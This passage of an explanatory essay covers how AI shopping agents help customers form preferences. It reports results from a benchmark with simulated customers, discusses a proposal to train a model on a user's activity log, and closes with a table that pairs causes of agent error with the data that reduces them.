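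In one study, researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Everybody needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. The study counted any stated preference, so it doesn't show whether these preferences would last or whether the explanation suggested them.

CoShop, the researchers' test for shopping agents, uses simulated customers who learn in this way. Each customer is based on a real person's record of buying clothes or rating films or books. The target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The agent has up to five exchanges with the customer and then recommends five items. It succeeds only if the customer picks the target based on the preferences they have formed by then.

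No model succeeded more than 56% of the time in any of the three categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the customer's preferences at the start, but 27.6% of the time after a conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when customers could answer every question immediately, and 27.7% when they needed examples or explanations for some features. The models could therefore search well, but did little to help customers form preferences. They showed examples but often left out important features, and they almost never explained anything technical. GPT-5.2 used one in five of its questions to confirm something customers had already said, which provides almost no information.

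The researchers then gave two of the models more data. In one version, the agent received the customer's past purchases or ratings. In the other, customers saw full descriptions of the items the agent mentioned. The table shows average success across the three categories.

| Version | GPT-4.1 mini | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 36% | 19% |
| With the customer's history | 24% | 13% |
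| With full descriptions of items | 46% | 30% |

Both models did worse with the history. GPT-4.1 mini's customers also formed fewer preferences with it, 28% of the possible total compared with 44% without it, so the agent may have relied on the history instead of the conversation. Giving the customer better information helped more than giving the agent more information about the customer. However, the researchers tested only two fairly weak models this way, and stronger ones might use a history better.

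CoShop also makes the problem easier than it is with real customers. As soon as a simulated customer learns about a feature, they want whatever the target item has, and they never change their mind. An agent can fail to inform such a customer, but it can't talk them into wanting the wrong thing. With a real customer, the tester would also have to check whether the preference lasted after the conversation.

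### Recording everything

The writer Gwern Branwen's proposal for Nenex, a personal wiki, is an ambitious version of the case for more data. The software would log what its user does in it and keep training a language model on the log to imitate the user.

Such a system could avoid some of the failures described above. Training changes the model itself, so it wouldn't have to find one relevant fact in a 128,000-token prompt. Dated records could reveal changes in taste. When a user corrected a suggestion, the correction would add a different kind of evidence to the log, much like an answer to a question.

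Longer histories helped models imitate book reviews and one volunteer's messages, but both tests measured wording. A model that imitated its user perfectly would also copy their impulses and false beliefs. A log of someone writing notes would also contain few choices that show how they trade one thing for another, such as what a tenant would give up for a quiet street.

A direct test would make two copies of an agent for each of several hundred people. One copy would receive another year of the person's log, and the other would receive the person's answers to 20 well-chosen questions, some with real money at stake. Both would then predict the person's paid choices, including some in situations that the log had never covered. In the lottery experiment, two paid choices were as useful to an agent as a written instruction, which gives some reason to expect the questions to do well. The log might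 still do better across a wider range of decisions.

### Matching the data to the error

A developer should therefore work out why an agent is wrong before collecting anything else.

| Cause of the error | What reduces it | Effect of more records of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, such as slips and misread questions | Repeating the measurement and averaging | The error shrinks |
| Context effects | Choices from varied situations, with a record of the options shown | The agent becomes more certain of the wrong figure |
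| Hypothetical bias | Choices with real stakes | More hypothetical answers repeat the exaggeration |
| Lack of identification | Outside assumptions about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake | None, even with unlimited records |
| Choices missing from the log | A sample of the missing choices | Little improvement |
| Changing tastes | Dated records and a model of the change, or asking the owner what has changed | An average becomes more out of date |
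| Irrelevant records in the prompt | Selecting the relevant ones | The relevant ones become harder to find |
| Preferences the owner hasn't formed | Examples, explanations or a trial | None until the owner forms a preference |
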